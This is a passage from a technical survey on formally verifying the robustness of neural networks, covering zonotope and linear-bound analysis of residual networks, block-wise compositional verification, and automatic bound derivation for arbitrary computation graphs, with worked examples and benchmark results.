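The range of the sum has half-width Σ|aᵢ + bᵢ| + Σ|pⱼ| + Σ|qⱼ|. Adding the two ranges instead would replace the first term with Σ|aᵢ| + Σ|bᵢ|. Sharing a symbol therefore reduces the half-width by 2·min(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) if its two coefficients have opposite signs, and leaves it unchanged if they have the same sign. In the example, the coefficients of ε₁ were 1 and −½, so sharing it reduced the half-width by 1, from 1.75 to 0.75.

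A program can store the coefficients as a matrix with one row per value and one column per symbol, as in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. Before adding two paths, it must line up their columns by symbol, with zeros where a path doesn't use a symbol. Suppose one path produces ¼ + ¼η and the other −¼ − ¼ζ. Their sum ranges over [−½, ½]. If each path had put its new symbol in the next free column, η and ζ would share a column and the computed sum would be exactly 0. This is unsound because η and ζ represent unrelated errors.

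Symbols that are fresh in one block are shared in the next, because the first block's output carries them into both of the next block's paths. Errors from earlier ReLUs can then partly cancel too. Albarghouthi notes that verifiers limit the number of symbols by occasionally projecting some out, which means replacing them with independent errors. If a verifier does this to a shared symbol on either path before the addition, it loses the cancellation.

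### Back-substitution through two branches

With linear bounds, a verifier works through the same addition backward, from output to input. GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues' verifier for graphics processors, computes DeepPoly's bounds for residual networks. Back-substitution starts at a later unit, and when it reaches the block's output y, the bound has the form m·y plus a constant, where m is a row of coefficients. Since y = x + f(x), GPUPoly sends a copy of m back along each path.

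Along a plain skip connection m does not change. For the other path, write f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x + c₁) + c₂. The coefficients first become mW₂. Crossing the ReLU multiplies each of them by the slope of the chord or of the lower line, depending on the coefficient's sign. With these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D, the coefficients at the head of the block are mW₂DW₁. GPUPoly then adds the two rows entry by entry:

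m + mW₂DW₁ = m(I + W₂DW₁).

The constants from both paths are also added together. In the example, m = 1, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1. The coefficient mW₂ is negative, so D = α and the sum is 1 − α, as before.

The program must add the coefficients before it substitutes numbers for x. With slope 1, the skip connection contributes x and the branch contributes −x. Adding them first gives 0, while bounding each path separately gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is worse than the box.

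In a convolutional network, most of the coefficients are zero, and the two paths have different patterns of zeros. Going back through a convolution with an f × f filter and stride s widens a patch of width W to (W − 1)s + f. Two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1, as in the second block of ResNet2b, widen a single position to 3 × 3 and then to 5 × 5. With 16 channels, the convolutional branch has up to 400 coefficients, compared with one for the skip connection. GPUPoly stores only the patches, so it has to align them correctly when it adds the coefficients from the two paths.

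Müller and colleagues describe the method for blocks with two branches of equal length that rejoin at a known layer. A verifier for arbitrary graphs has to find where the branches rejoin.

### Training residual networks for provability

A precise domain helps little if the network itself has hardly any margin, so part of the early progress came from training. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) trained networks with their system DiffAI, which passes a box of altered images through the network's abstract transformers. Training then reduces the worst loss that the resulting enclosure allows.

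Their domain, the hybrid zonotope, goes back to Goubault and Putot (2008). It describes each value as

c + bβ + Σ eⱼεⱼ,

where the symbols εⱼ are shared as in an ordinary zonotope, and β is a private symbol that no other value uses. With no shared symbols this is a box. At an addition, shared coefficients can cancel, but private errors only accumulate.

Let x = β, where β is a private error term in [−1, 1], and let the branch compute f(x) = −½x. The branch's output has a private error of ½, so the sum x + f(x) has an error of 1 + ½ = 1.5, although x − ½x always lies in [−½, ½]. If we rename β as a shared symbol before the paths split, the set of possible values of x stays the same but the sum is exact.

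Mirman and colleagues turned this renaming into a layer of the network. A correlation layer converts the private errors of selected values into shared symbols. One version selects the k values with the largest upper bounds. A decorrelation layer removes selected shared symbols and adds the absolute value of each coefficient to the private error of the value it belonged to. These abstract layers affect only the analysis, not the network's outputs. A designer can use them to choose where in the network the analysis does the extra work of tracking dependencies.

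On ResNet-Tiny, a 12-layer network, one arrangement created 32 shared symbols before the first layer, then kept 8 after that layer, 4 after the first residual block and none after the second. It created 10 new ones before the fully connected layers. This raised the share of test images with a robustness proof from 17.7% to 19.6%, but accuracy fell from 29.4% to 29.0% and each training pass took 220 seconds instead of 130. An arrangement with many more abstract layers took 345 seconds per pass and reached 19.2%, so the placement of these layers mattered more than their number.

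The best results for several architectures are below. The test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and every pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its full range.

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 36.4% | 21.9% |
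| ResNet-Large | 639,000 | 38.1% | 3.0% |

The only abstract layer in ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 was the correlation layer that every network had before its last linear layer. For DenseNet-100, even verification used only boxes. These networks show that training can make a very large residual network provable with a coarse domain, but they are not evidence that shared symbols were responsible.

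Mirman and colleagues suspect that the skip connections helped. A deep residual network contains very short paths from input to output, so training might first produce a small network that is easy to verify, then bring in the other layers where they do little harm. ResNet-Large fits this idea, since its shortest path was longer than any other network's and it had by far the fewest proofs. But this is weak support, because each training pass took so long that they stopped after 100.

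All of these accuracies are low. Certified training has improved since then, at least for networks without skip connections. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list a plain convolutional network that reaches 57.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and is provably robust on 35.49% of the images at the same perturbation size of 8/255.

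### GPUPoly on networks with up to a million neurons

GPUPoly made full back-substitution feasible for networks the size of ResNet-34. It uses the zeros in convolutional layers and avoids work on stable units. It first pushes a box through the network and skips back-substitution for any ReLU that the box shows to be stable. For the remaining units, it keeps checking the ranges during back-substitution and drops each unit once it is shown to be stable. The bounds are as precise as DeepPoly's and also account for rounding errors.

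Müller and colleagues tested six residual networks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, leaving out those that each network misclassified. They compared against CROWN-IBP, which computes the inner ranges with boxes and back-substitutes only from the output. Its public version did not support residual networks, so they wrote their own, which was slower but equally precise.

Two of the networks, ResNet-Tiny and ResNet-18, were trained adversarially, using images altered by an attack but no abstract analysis. With pixel changes of up to 1/500, GPUPoly proved robustness for 651 of 768 images on ResNet-Tiny and 648 of 823 on ResNet-18, while CROWN-IBP proved it for no images on either network.

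The experiment doesn't show how much the residual additions contributed to CROWN-IBP's failure. Boxes lose the connection between the two paths in every residual block, but CROWN-IBP also proved nothing on three ordinarily trained networks without skip connections, where GPUPoly proved more than 20,000 properties. Box ranges become too wide in any deep network whose training did not keep them narrow.

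The other four networks came from DiffAI. Compared with the earlier networks, pixels could change about 16 times as much (by 8/255), and CROWN-IBP succeeded more often. GPUPoly still proved more properties, 1,001 against CROWN-IBP's 581. On the 34-layer network with 967,000 neurons, GPUPoly proved 229 of 356 properties, with a median time of 34.5 milliseconds.

This speed depends on how the network was trained as much as on the program. The median time was 16.9 milliseconds on the DiffAI version of ResNet-18 and 397 seconds on the adversarially trained version, which has the same number of neurons. The initial box pass settles most units in the DiffAI version, but in the other, GPUPoly has to carry out most of the back-substitutions, each through all the earlier blocks. The faster network is also less accurate, classifying 372 of the 1,000 images correctly, compared with 823 for the slower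 one.

### Residual networks in 2026

Support for residual networks is now common in verification tools. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, compared their tool with the DeepPoly implementation in MathWorks' AI Verification Library, which gained support for residual networks in 2024. NNV3 uses star sets, which are like zonotopes except that linear constraints may tie the symbols together:

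x = c + Σ αᵢvᵢ, with Pα ≤ q.

The constraints allow an analysis to keep the whole triangle around an unstable ReLU, but it must solve linear programs to do so. For x − r with r = ReLU(x), the constraint r ≥ x gives the upper bound of 0 and the chord gives the lower bound of −1, so the result is exact. The result for x + r is also exact, and the analysis doesn't have to choose a slope in either case.

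The comparison used an eight-layer residual network for handwritten digits, 25 test images and four sizes of perturbation. NNV3 ran a relaxed version of its analysis, which gives up some precision for speed. Both tools proved every case, so only the running times differ:

| Largest pixel change | DeepPoly (MathWorks) | NNV3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 10.29 s | 6.13 s |
| 2/255 | 10.32 s | 8.80 s |
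| 4/255 | 10.28 s | 13.94 s |
| 8/255 | 10.41 s | 34.94 s |

As the perturbations get larger, DeepPoly's running time hardly changes but NNV3's grows almost sixfold, presumably because more ReLUs become unstable and each one adds a variable and constraints to the linear programs. The test was too easy to show whether these extra constraints ever let NNV3 prove something that DeepPoly can't.

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on has harder cases, including two networks that classify photographs into 100 classes and have eight residual blocks each. The larger one is almost a standard ResNet-18. With 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties and found counterexamples to 33, leaving 40 undecided. NNV proved 93. On a similar network for 200 classes and larger images, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 139 of 200 properties. Two researchers created Vibecheck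 in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones, but never splits the problem into cases. It proved none of these 400 properties. This result understates what linear bounds can do, because the benchmark's designers had removed every property that CROWN could prove with fixed slopes. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so it may sometimes have run out of time. Optimising the slope was enough to make x − ReLU(x) exact, but it produced no additional proofs on these networks. The leading tools combine slope optimisation with branch-and-bound.

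Memory is also a limit, because back-substitution through a residual block holds the coefficient rows for both paths until it can add them. Müller and colleagues considered an existing GPU version of full CROWN for their comparison, but it ran out of memory on most of their networks. GPUPoly can process the rows in smaller portions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still identifies memory as α,β-CROWN's bottleneck, because the weights and coefficient matrices must fit on a single accelerator. The paper investigates spreading them over several accelerators. Researchers who need many proofs often choose a small network instead. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses a four-layer residual network, partly to make verification easier, and allows α,β-CROWN five minutes per property.

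## A deep residual network verified one block at a time

In a deep residual network, back-substitution carries coefficients through every earlier block, so the verifier must keep the bounds of all those blocks in memory. It can avoid this by cutting the network into sub-networks, proving a theorem about each and combining the theorems. This is compositional verification in a second sense, because it combines theorems about whole blocks instead of rules for single operations. Any sound method can be used to prove each theorem.

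### Joining two proofs

Let N₁ be the part of the network before the cut and N₂ the part after it, so that the network computes N₂(N₁(x)). Let X be the input region, Y the set of acceptable outputs and A a set of values at the cut. Suppose we can prove two statements:

- N₁(x) ∈ A for every x ∈ X;
- N₂(z) ∈ Y for every z ∈ A.

Then N₂(N₁(x)) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X, because N₁(x) is one of the points z that the second statement covers. For K sub-networks, repeating this step K − 1 times joins K statements through K − 1 intermediate sets.

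This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which N₁ guarantees A and the proof about N₂ assumes it. The method is much older than neural network verification. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes it for systems that combine a neural network with other components, and describes finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. A must be large enough for the statement about N₁ to be true, but small enough for the statement about N₂ to be true as well. A program can guess A instead of computing it with an abstract transformer, since a bad guess makes one of the proofs fail and cannot lead to a false conclusion.

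### Where to cut, and what a box forgets

A single vector passes from each residual block to the next. A cut inside a block crosses two vectors, one in the branch and one on the skip connection, so A has to describe both.

The block x − ReLU(x) from the previous section shows why the position of the cut matters. If we cut just before the subtraction and use a box there, even a precise verifier gets only the range [−2, 1]. Cutting after the subtraction lets the verifier analyse the whole block at once and pass on the exact range, [−1, 0].

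Cuts between blocks lose dependencies too if A is a box. In the small feed-forward network with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, a cut after a and b replaces the diamond of possible (a, b) pairs with the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. Even if the verifier is exact on both sides of the cut, it can't prove an upper bound on the output y below 4, which is twice the true maximum.

In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept this loss so that a problem fits on special-purpose hardware, which can handle only a few binary variables. They enclose the output of the early layers in a box and run their solver only on the later layers. Their method is complete when it runs on a whole ReLU network, but not when they split the network this way.

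### BBPoly: jumping over a block

In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) pass more than interval bounds from one block to the next. Their verifier, BBPoly, extends the CPU version of DeepPoly. It treats each residual block as a unit in residual networks and groups three affine layers at a time in other networks.

Within a block, BBPoly works like DeepPoly. At the end of the block, it stores a block summary, which bounds each output below and above by linear functions of the block's inputs. BBPoly can then delete the linear bounds of the block's intermediate layers. When back-substitution from a later layer reaches the end of the block, BBPoly substitutes the summary and continues from the block's start.

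DeepPoly's own example, which adds a second hidden layer to the small network, shows what the jump costs. Let p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b), and let the block end at y = p + q and d = p − q. Its summary contains the bounds y ≤ x₁ + 2 and d ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1, both derived earlier. The network's first output is ReLU(y) + ReLU(d) + 1, which is at most y + ½d + 2. Substituting the summary gives

y + ½d + 2 ≤ (x₁ + 2) + ½(½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1) + 2 = 1.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 4.5 ≤ 6,

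while going back layer by layer gives

y + ½d + 2 = 1.5p + 0.5q + 2 ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 ≤ 5.5.

The difference comes from q, which has a plus sign in y and a minus sign in d. Layer-by-layer substitution combines the two terms into 0.5q before bounding q. The block summary has already bounded them separately, replacing q with its upper line in y and with 0 in d, as if q could be large and small at once. Zhong and colleagues choose a different lower line for q and also get 6. Block summaries prevent cancellation between terms in the values inside a block, though terms in the block's inputs can still cancel.

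Jumping alone reduces DeepPoly's running time only by a constant factor, so it is still of order n²N³ for n layers of N units. Two variants reduce it to order nN³. One stops each back-substitution after a fixed number of steps, counting a jump over a whole block as one step. The other writes every summary in terms of the network's inputs, so a single jump reaches them and BBPoly can discard all earlier blocks.

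Zhong and colleagues tested both variants on residual networks from DiffAI, the training system described in the previous section. They used the correctly classified images among 100 CIFAR-10 test images, pixel changes of up to 8/255 and a 24-core machine without a graphics processor. The times are averages per image:

| Network | Images | Proved, four steps | Time | Proved, summary over inputs | Time |
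|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 41 | 35 | 67 min | 36 | 29 min |
| ResNet18 | 46 | 29 | 54 min | 29 | 16 min |
| ResNet34 | 39 | 21 | 42 min | 22 | 22 min |

DeepPoly proved nothing within the three-hour limit per image. Without the limit, it took about 29 hours for one image on ResNet18 with pixel changes of 0.002, while BBPoly with summaries over the inputs took 22 minutes. With changes of 8/255, DeepPoly took about 41 hours for one image. On one ResNet18 image, summaries over the inputs reduced peak memory from 20.6 to 11.4 gigabytes.

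Since DeepPoly did not finish, we can't tell from the table how much precision the summaries lose. On smaller networks, the loss ranges from slight to severe. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 62,000 neurons and pixel changes of 0.004, block summaries verified 42 images, compared with 46 for DeepPoly, in less than half the time. For a nine-layer fully connected network with changes of 0.01, they verified 18 images, compared with 67 for DeepPoly, and took only 12% less time. Using blocks of five layers instead of three raised the number verified from 18 to 37, as one would expect if the losses occur at the jumps.

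Müller and colleagues' GPUPoly results, obtained without such shortcuts, can be roughly compared with those for ResNet34. GPUPoly verified 64% of the images on a DiffAI network of the same size, while BBPoly verified 56%. GPUPoly was expected to verify more, but BBPoly's 39 images are too few to measure the difference. GPUPoly typically took a fraction of a second per image, so on networks like this one, using a graphics processor removes most of the need to save time with summaries, but not the need to save memory.

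### CoVeNN: guessing the box and repairing it

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) describes CoVeNN, which uses an existing verifier for the sub-proofs and searches for the sets that connect them. These sets are boxes, so the method works with any activation function that the verifier supports.

CoVeNN automatically selects where to cut the network, favoring places where a layer begins and few values cross. Each cut loses some information, so cutting after every block would lose more than necessary. CoVeNN therefore cuts late, making each sub-network as large as the verifier can handle. It splits a network with 36 residual blocks into only three parts.

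The search for a box starts with a coarse pass, in which the verifier computes a sound box at each cut. If the last sub-network satisfies the property on its box, the proof is complete. Otherwise CoVeNN refines the boxes for up to four rounds. With a single cut, a round has four steps:

1. A gradient-based search looks for the smallest and largest values that N₁ actually produces at the cut. The box around these values is usually too small to be valid.
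2. CoVeNN guesses bounds between this box and the sound one, but only for the values with the widest ranges.
3. The verifier tries to prove the guessed bounds. Where it fails, CoVeNN weakens the guess just enough to make it valid.
4. The verifier tries the property again on N₂ with the new box.

In an example with two values at the cut, the sound box is [−5, 5] × [−10, 10], and the proof about N₂ fails on it. The search finds values filling [−2, 2] × [−4, 4], and CoVeNN tries the box [−3, 3] × [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove that all values lie in this box, but it does prove weaker bounds. For the first value, z₁, it can't show z₁ + 3 ≥ 0 but does show z₁ + 3 ≥ −1, so z₁ ≥ −4. Repairing every bound this way gives [−4, 4] × [−7, 7], and the proof about N₂ succeeds on this box.

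Refinement can at best reach the smallest box around the actual values. In the example with a and b, [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] is already that box, so more rounds would not help.

### Solved properties and memory

The main test used 20 robustness properties for each of seven networks, a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory and a limit of one hour per property. Four networks are residual classifiers for CIFAR-10. The other three are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and then reconstruct it. For these, the property limits how far the reconstruction of an altered image may be from the original image. Duong and colleagues compared CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a verifier that records impossible combinations of ReLU states so as not to try them again. The CoVeNN columns use NeuralSAT for the sub-proofs, and the table gives the number of properties proved:

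| Network | Neurons | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN, no refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 residual blocks | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 12 residual blocks | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 18 residual blocks | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 36 residual blocks | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
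| Total of 140 | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

On the residual networks, most of the gain comes from fitting the problem into memory. CoVeNN did not cut the network with six blocks, and it proved no more properties on it than NeuralSAT alone. On the larger residual networks, the other verifiers proved nothing, while CoVeNN proved 31 properties with its first coarse boxes. Refinement raised the total to 40, and all nine extra proofs were for the network with 18 blocks. On the autoencoders, refinement accounts for 41 of the 44 proofs.

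A second test measured memory use as the number of residual blocks grew, with ten properties per network. Both existing verifiers completed every case up to nine blocks and ran out of memory on every case from 12 blocks up. CoVeNN stayed within 24 gigabytes throughout and proved seven properties at 12 blocks, eight at 18 and six at 36. Up to nine blocks, it proved as many properties as NeuralSAT. This is only weak evidence that cutting a network loses little precision, because CoVeNN may not have cut these smaller networks.

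The precision lost on the large networks is unknown. No verifier in the study could resolve 42 of the 140 properties. These properties may be false, the boxes at the cuts may have been too coarse, or the sub-proofs may have been too hard. CoVeNN can't distinguish these cases because it returns only "proved" or "unknown".

Refinement also takes time. It averaged about half a round on the residual networks that CoVeNN split, but 3.2 rounds on the deep autoencoder, where 15 of the 20 properties timed out. CoVeNN proved 83 properties in all when it guessed 64 bounds per round, and 95 when it guessed 128. With 256 it proved only 91 or 92, because checking the guesses took too long.

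The overall ratio of nearly seven to one reflects the choice of networks, since Duong and colleagues looked for problems too hard for existing tools. A processor with more memory would let the other verifiers prove more. They also did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers do for competitions. With α,β-CROWN doing the sub-proofs, CoVeNN proved 59 properties. Nearly all of the shortfall relative to NeuralSAT was on the autoencoders, which contain a type of layer that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support. On the residual networks, CoVeNN proved 49 properties with α,β-CROWN and 51 with NeuralSAT.

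Spreading the verifier's data over several graphics processors is an alternative to cutting the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways of doing this with two processors. One divides only the stored weights and reassembles them layer by layer. The bounds stay identical to the last bit, and peak memory falls by 34–39% on wide fully connected networks. But this method saved no memory on a large residual network for CIFAR-100. The weights took up about 95 megabytes, while each processor still held all of the optimised ReLU slopes, which took up more than 4 gigabytes. A cut reduces the memory needed for both weights and slopes, because the verifier handles fewer layers at a time.

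The other way also divides the coefficient matrices and roughly halves peak memory, but it uses boxes for some of the inner ranges. This shifted the output bounds by up to 5.6 on four-layer networks for handwritten digits and by up to 792 on six-layer ones.

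## An arbitrary computation graph: bounds derived automatically

GPUPoly and BBPoly carry linear bounds through residual blocks whose layout the programmer knows in advance. Other architectures combine values in other patterns, and researchers used to derive the bounds for each one by hand. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) cites separate extensions to residual, graph convolutional and recurrent networks and to Transformers, each with its own implementation. It compares this manual work to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers wrote gradient code by hand for every new network.

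Their library, auto_LiRPA (LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis"), derives linear bounds from the computation graph of a PyTorch model. The graph can also contain more than a network. In control engineering, for example, one way to prove a system stable is to find a function V whose value falls at every time step. This requires bounding V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), where π is the controller and f gives the system's next state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* treats this whole expression as one graph. V, f and π all take the state x as input, and V occurs twice, so bounding the parts separately would lose many of the dependencies between them.

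### Forward and backward mode

In forward mode, the program moves from the inputs towards the output and computes lower and upper bounds on each node as linear functions of the network's inputs. Backward mode extends the back-substitution of the earlier sections to any graph. It starts with the output and replaces each value with bounds in terms of the values it was computed from, until only inputs remain.

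Xu and colleagues compare the two on a small network with inputs x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]:

p = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), q = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),
r = ReLU(4p − 2q), s = ReLU(2p + q), y = −2r + s.

With 0 as the lower line of every unstable ReLU, the results are:

| Method | Range of y |
|---|---|
| Boxes | [−56, 32] |
| Forward mode | [−56, 24.3] |
| Backward mode | [−42, 24.3] |
| Exact | [−33, 18.9] |

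The lower bounds differ because r and s both depend on p. The chord for r is 0.4375(4p − 2q) + 15.75, and s equals 2p + q because that sum is never negative. Backward mode therefore gets

y ≥ −3.5p + 1.75q − 31.5 + 2p + q = −1.5p + 2.75q − 31.5

and only then replaces p by a bound. Forward mode has already bounded r and s in terms of the inputs, using the upper line of p for r and the lower line for s. The term 2p has become 0 and can no longer offset −3.5p. Since p can reach 7, this costs 14, the whole difference between −42 and −56. BBPoly's block summaries lose precision in the same way.

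### The rule for each operation

For backward mode, every operation needs a rule that turns a coefficient on its output into coefficients on its inputs. Suppose the current upper bound contains the term A·h, where h is the operation's output and u₁, …, uⱼ are its inputs. The rule must return coefficients Λ₁, …, Λⱼ and a constant Δ such that

A·h ≤ Λ₁u₁ + … + Λⱼuⱼ + Δ

for all values the inputs can take. A similar rule with the inequality reversed serves the lower bound.

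For an affine operation h = Wu + b, the coefficient is AW and the constant is Ab. For an activation function with a lower line su + t and an upper line Su + T, the upper bound uses

Λ = A⁺S + A⁻s, Δ = A⁺T + A⁻t,

where A⁺ and A⁻ are the positive and negative parts of A. This is the sign rule from CROWN. Operations with two uncertain inputs, such as multiplication and division, follow the same pattern but need a linear bound in both inputs. Most common layers reduce to these three types. A matrix product, for example, consists of multiplications followed by sums.

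### The backward pass, step by step

The pass keeps a coefficient matrix Aᵢ for each node i and one running constant d. The lower and upper bounds each have their own Aᵢ and d. A node's predecessors are the nodes whose values it takes as input, and its successors are the nodes that take its value as input.

1. Set A to the identity matrix at the output and to 0 everywhere else. Set d to 0. The bound now states that the output equals itself.
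2. Walk back from the output and count each node's successors. Ignore successors that do not lead to the output.
3. Put the output node in a queue.
4. Take a node i from the queue and apply its rule to Aᵢ.
5. Add the resulting coefficients to those already stored at each predecessor, and add the constant to d. Then set Aᵢ to 0.
6. Lower each predecessor's count by one. If the count reaches 0 and the predecessor is an operation, put it in the queue.
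7. Repeat from step 4 until the queue is empty.

The restriction in step 2 matters when the program bounds an inner value, which it must do to find the input range of a ReLU. The program then treats the inner node as the output. Later operations never enter the queue, so a node that waited for them would never be processed.

The soundness theorem states that, when the pass ends, every input x in the region satisfies

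Σ A̲ᵢhᵢ(x) + d̲ ≤ output(x) ≤ Σ A̅ᵢhᵢ(x) + d̅,

where hᵢ(x) is the value at node i, and only network inputs still have non-zero coefficients. The bars below and above mark the copies for the lower and upper bound.

The inequalities hold at the start because both bounds equal the output. They continue to hold because processing node i replaces the term Aᵢhᵢ with something at least as large in the upper bound and something no larger in the lower bound. The pass also processes every operation exactly once, after all its successors. To prove this, we number the nodes in topological order and use induction backwards from the output. If the pass has processed all nodes after i exactly once, the count of i has fallen to 0 and i has entered the queue once. No successor can add to Aᵢ later, so Aᵢ stays 0 after step 5.

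The theorem assumes that the rules for single operations are correct. A ReLU's chord is a valid bound only if its input range is correct, so the ranges at inner nodes must also come from a sound analysis.

### A graph with a branch

Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and let

a = x₁ + x₂, p = ReLU(a), y = a − p − x₂.

Both p and y take a as an input, and both a and y take x₂. The graph computes the smaller of x₁ and −x₂, so the exact range of y is [−1, 1], but box bounds give [−5, 3].

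The backward pass for the lower bound uses the chord p ≤ ½a + 1, since a ranges over [−2, 2].

| Node processed | y | p | a | x₁ | x₂ | Constant | Successors of a still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| y | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | −½ | −1 | 0 |

The last row gives the lower bound y ≥ ½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1, whose minimum is −2. In the upper bound, p has a negative coefficient, so the rule uses the lower line αa. This gives y ≤ (1 − α)x₁ − αx₂, whose maximum is 1 for every α between 0 and 1.

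After the first step, a already has a coefficient, but the contribution from p is still missing. If the program processed a now, it would have to process it again later. In this graph that would only waste time, because a is affine. If a were an unstable ReLU, the program would bound the coefficient 1 with the lower line and the later coefficient −½ with the chord, as if a could be small on one path and large on the other. Adding the coefficients first gives ½, which needs only the lower line. The counter also ensures that the pass visits each node only once, even though a chain of k residual blocks has 2ᵏ paths from end to start.

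### Products of two uncertain values

Recurrent cells often multiply a state by a gate, a computed number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the state to keep. Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, multiplies computed values by computed weights. A graph network with uncertain edges multiplies each message by an uncertain factor that switches it on or off. None of these operations is affine, because both factors can vary.

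Let x lie in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂]. Then x − l₁, u₁ − x, y − l₂ and u₂ − y are all non-negative, and so are their products. Multiplying out gives two lower and two upper bounds:

(x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂,
(u₁ − x)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂,
(x − l₁)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂,
(u₁ − x)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂.

The error of each bound equals the product on its left. The first bound, for example, is exact where x = l₁ or y = l₂, and its error is largest at x = u₁, y = u₂, where it equals (u₁ − l₁)(u₂ − l₂). Halving both ranges divides this maximum error by four, so splitting into cases is effective for products.

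A backward pass can use only one lower and one upper bound per product, and the choice affects how tight the result is. Suppose a cell computes h − gh, with a state h in [−1, 1] and a gate g in [0, 1]. The exact range is [−1, 1], but boxes give [−2, 2]. The two lower bounds on the product are gh ≥ −g and gh ≥ g + h − 1. The first gives h − gh ≤ h + g ≤ 2, which is no better than the box. The second cancels the h terms and gives h − gh ≤ 1 − g ≤ 1, which is exact. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound, so a program can optimise the weight in the same way as a ReLU's slope.

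These bounds ignore any connection between the two factors. If a network computes x·x with x in [−1, 1], the lower bounds are −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, and every weighted average of them has a minimum of −1 or less. A separate rule for squaring, which treats x² as a function of one input, gives a lower bound of 0.

Xu and colleagues credit earlier work on Transformers with the first relaxation of multiplication in this kind of analysis. They also use this relaxation to treat a network's weights as uncertain inputs, since every layer after the first then multiplies two uncertain quantities. They used the resulting bounds to train small image classifiers whose loss provably stays low when the weights shift slightly. Test accuracy tended to improve, especially with very large training batches, though they could not rule out that the improvement was a side effect of the training objective.

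### What the inner ranges cost

The time an analysis takes depends mostly on how the program finds the inner ranges. Let r be the time for one ordinary run of the network. The last column of the table gives the number of runs, up to constant factors, for an image classifier with 3,072 uncertain inputs, 10 output scores and 100,000 hidden units that need ranges.

| Scheme | Source of the inner ranges | Order of cost | Runs in the example |
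|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | boxes | r | 1 |
| Interval plus backward | boxes | outputs × r | 10 |
| Forward plus backward | forward mode | inputs × r | 3,000 |
| Full backward | a backward pass for each unit | units × r | 100,000 |

Forward mode takes a lot of memory and computation here because each node stores a coefficient for every uncertain input. It suits networks with few inputs and many outputs, such as image generators. Combining interval and backward modes extends CROWN-IBP's scheme to any graph. The resulting box ranges are often too wide unless training has kept them narrow, as CROWN-IBP's results against GPUPoly showed.

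Xu and colleagues' results for a Transformer that classifies sentence sentiment show the same effect. An attacker may replace words with synonyms, and the table gives the share of test sentences for which each scheme proved that the answer stays correct. With ordinary training, the network had 82.0% accuracy.

| Scheme | One word replaced | Up to six words |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Forward | 60.6% | 35.0% |
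| Forward plus backward | 65.0% | 38.7% |

The choice of scheme mattered much less when the bounds were used in training. For up to six replaced words, a Transformer reached 76.6% when trained with boxes and 77.4% when trained with interval plus backward. On a recurrent network with ordinary training, all three schemes proved almost nothing.

Training repeats the analysis for every batch of examples, so even a cost proportional to the number of labels is a problem when there are hundreds. Xu and colleagues avoid it by adding the training loss to the graph as the last node. The loss is the logarithm of

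S = Σ exp(−mᵢ),

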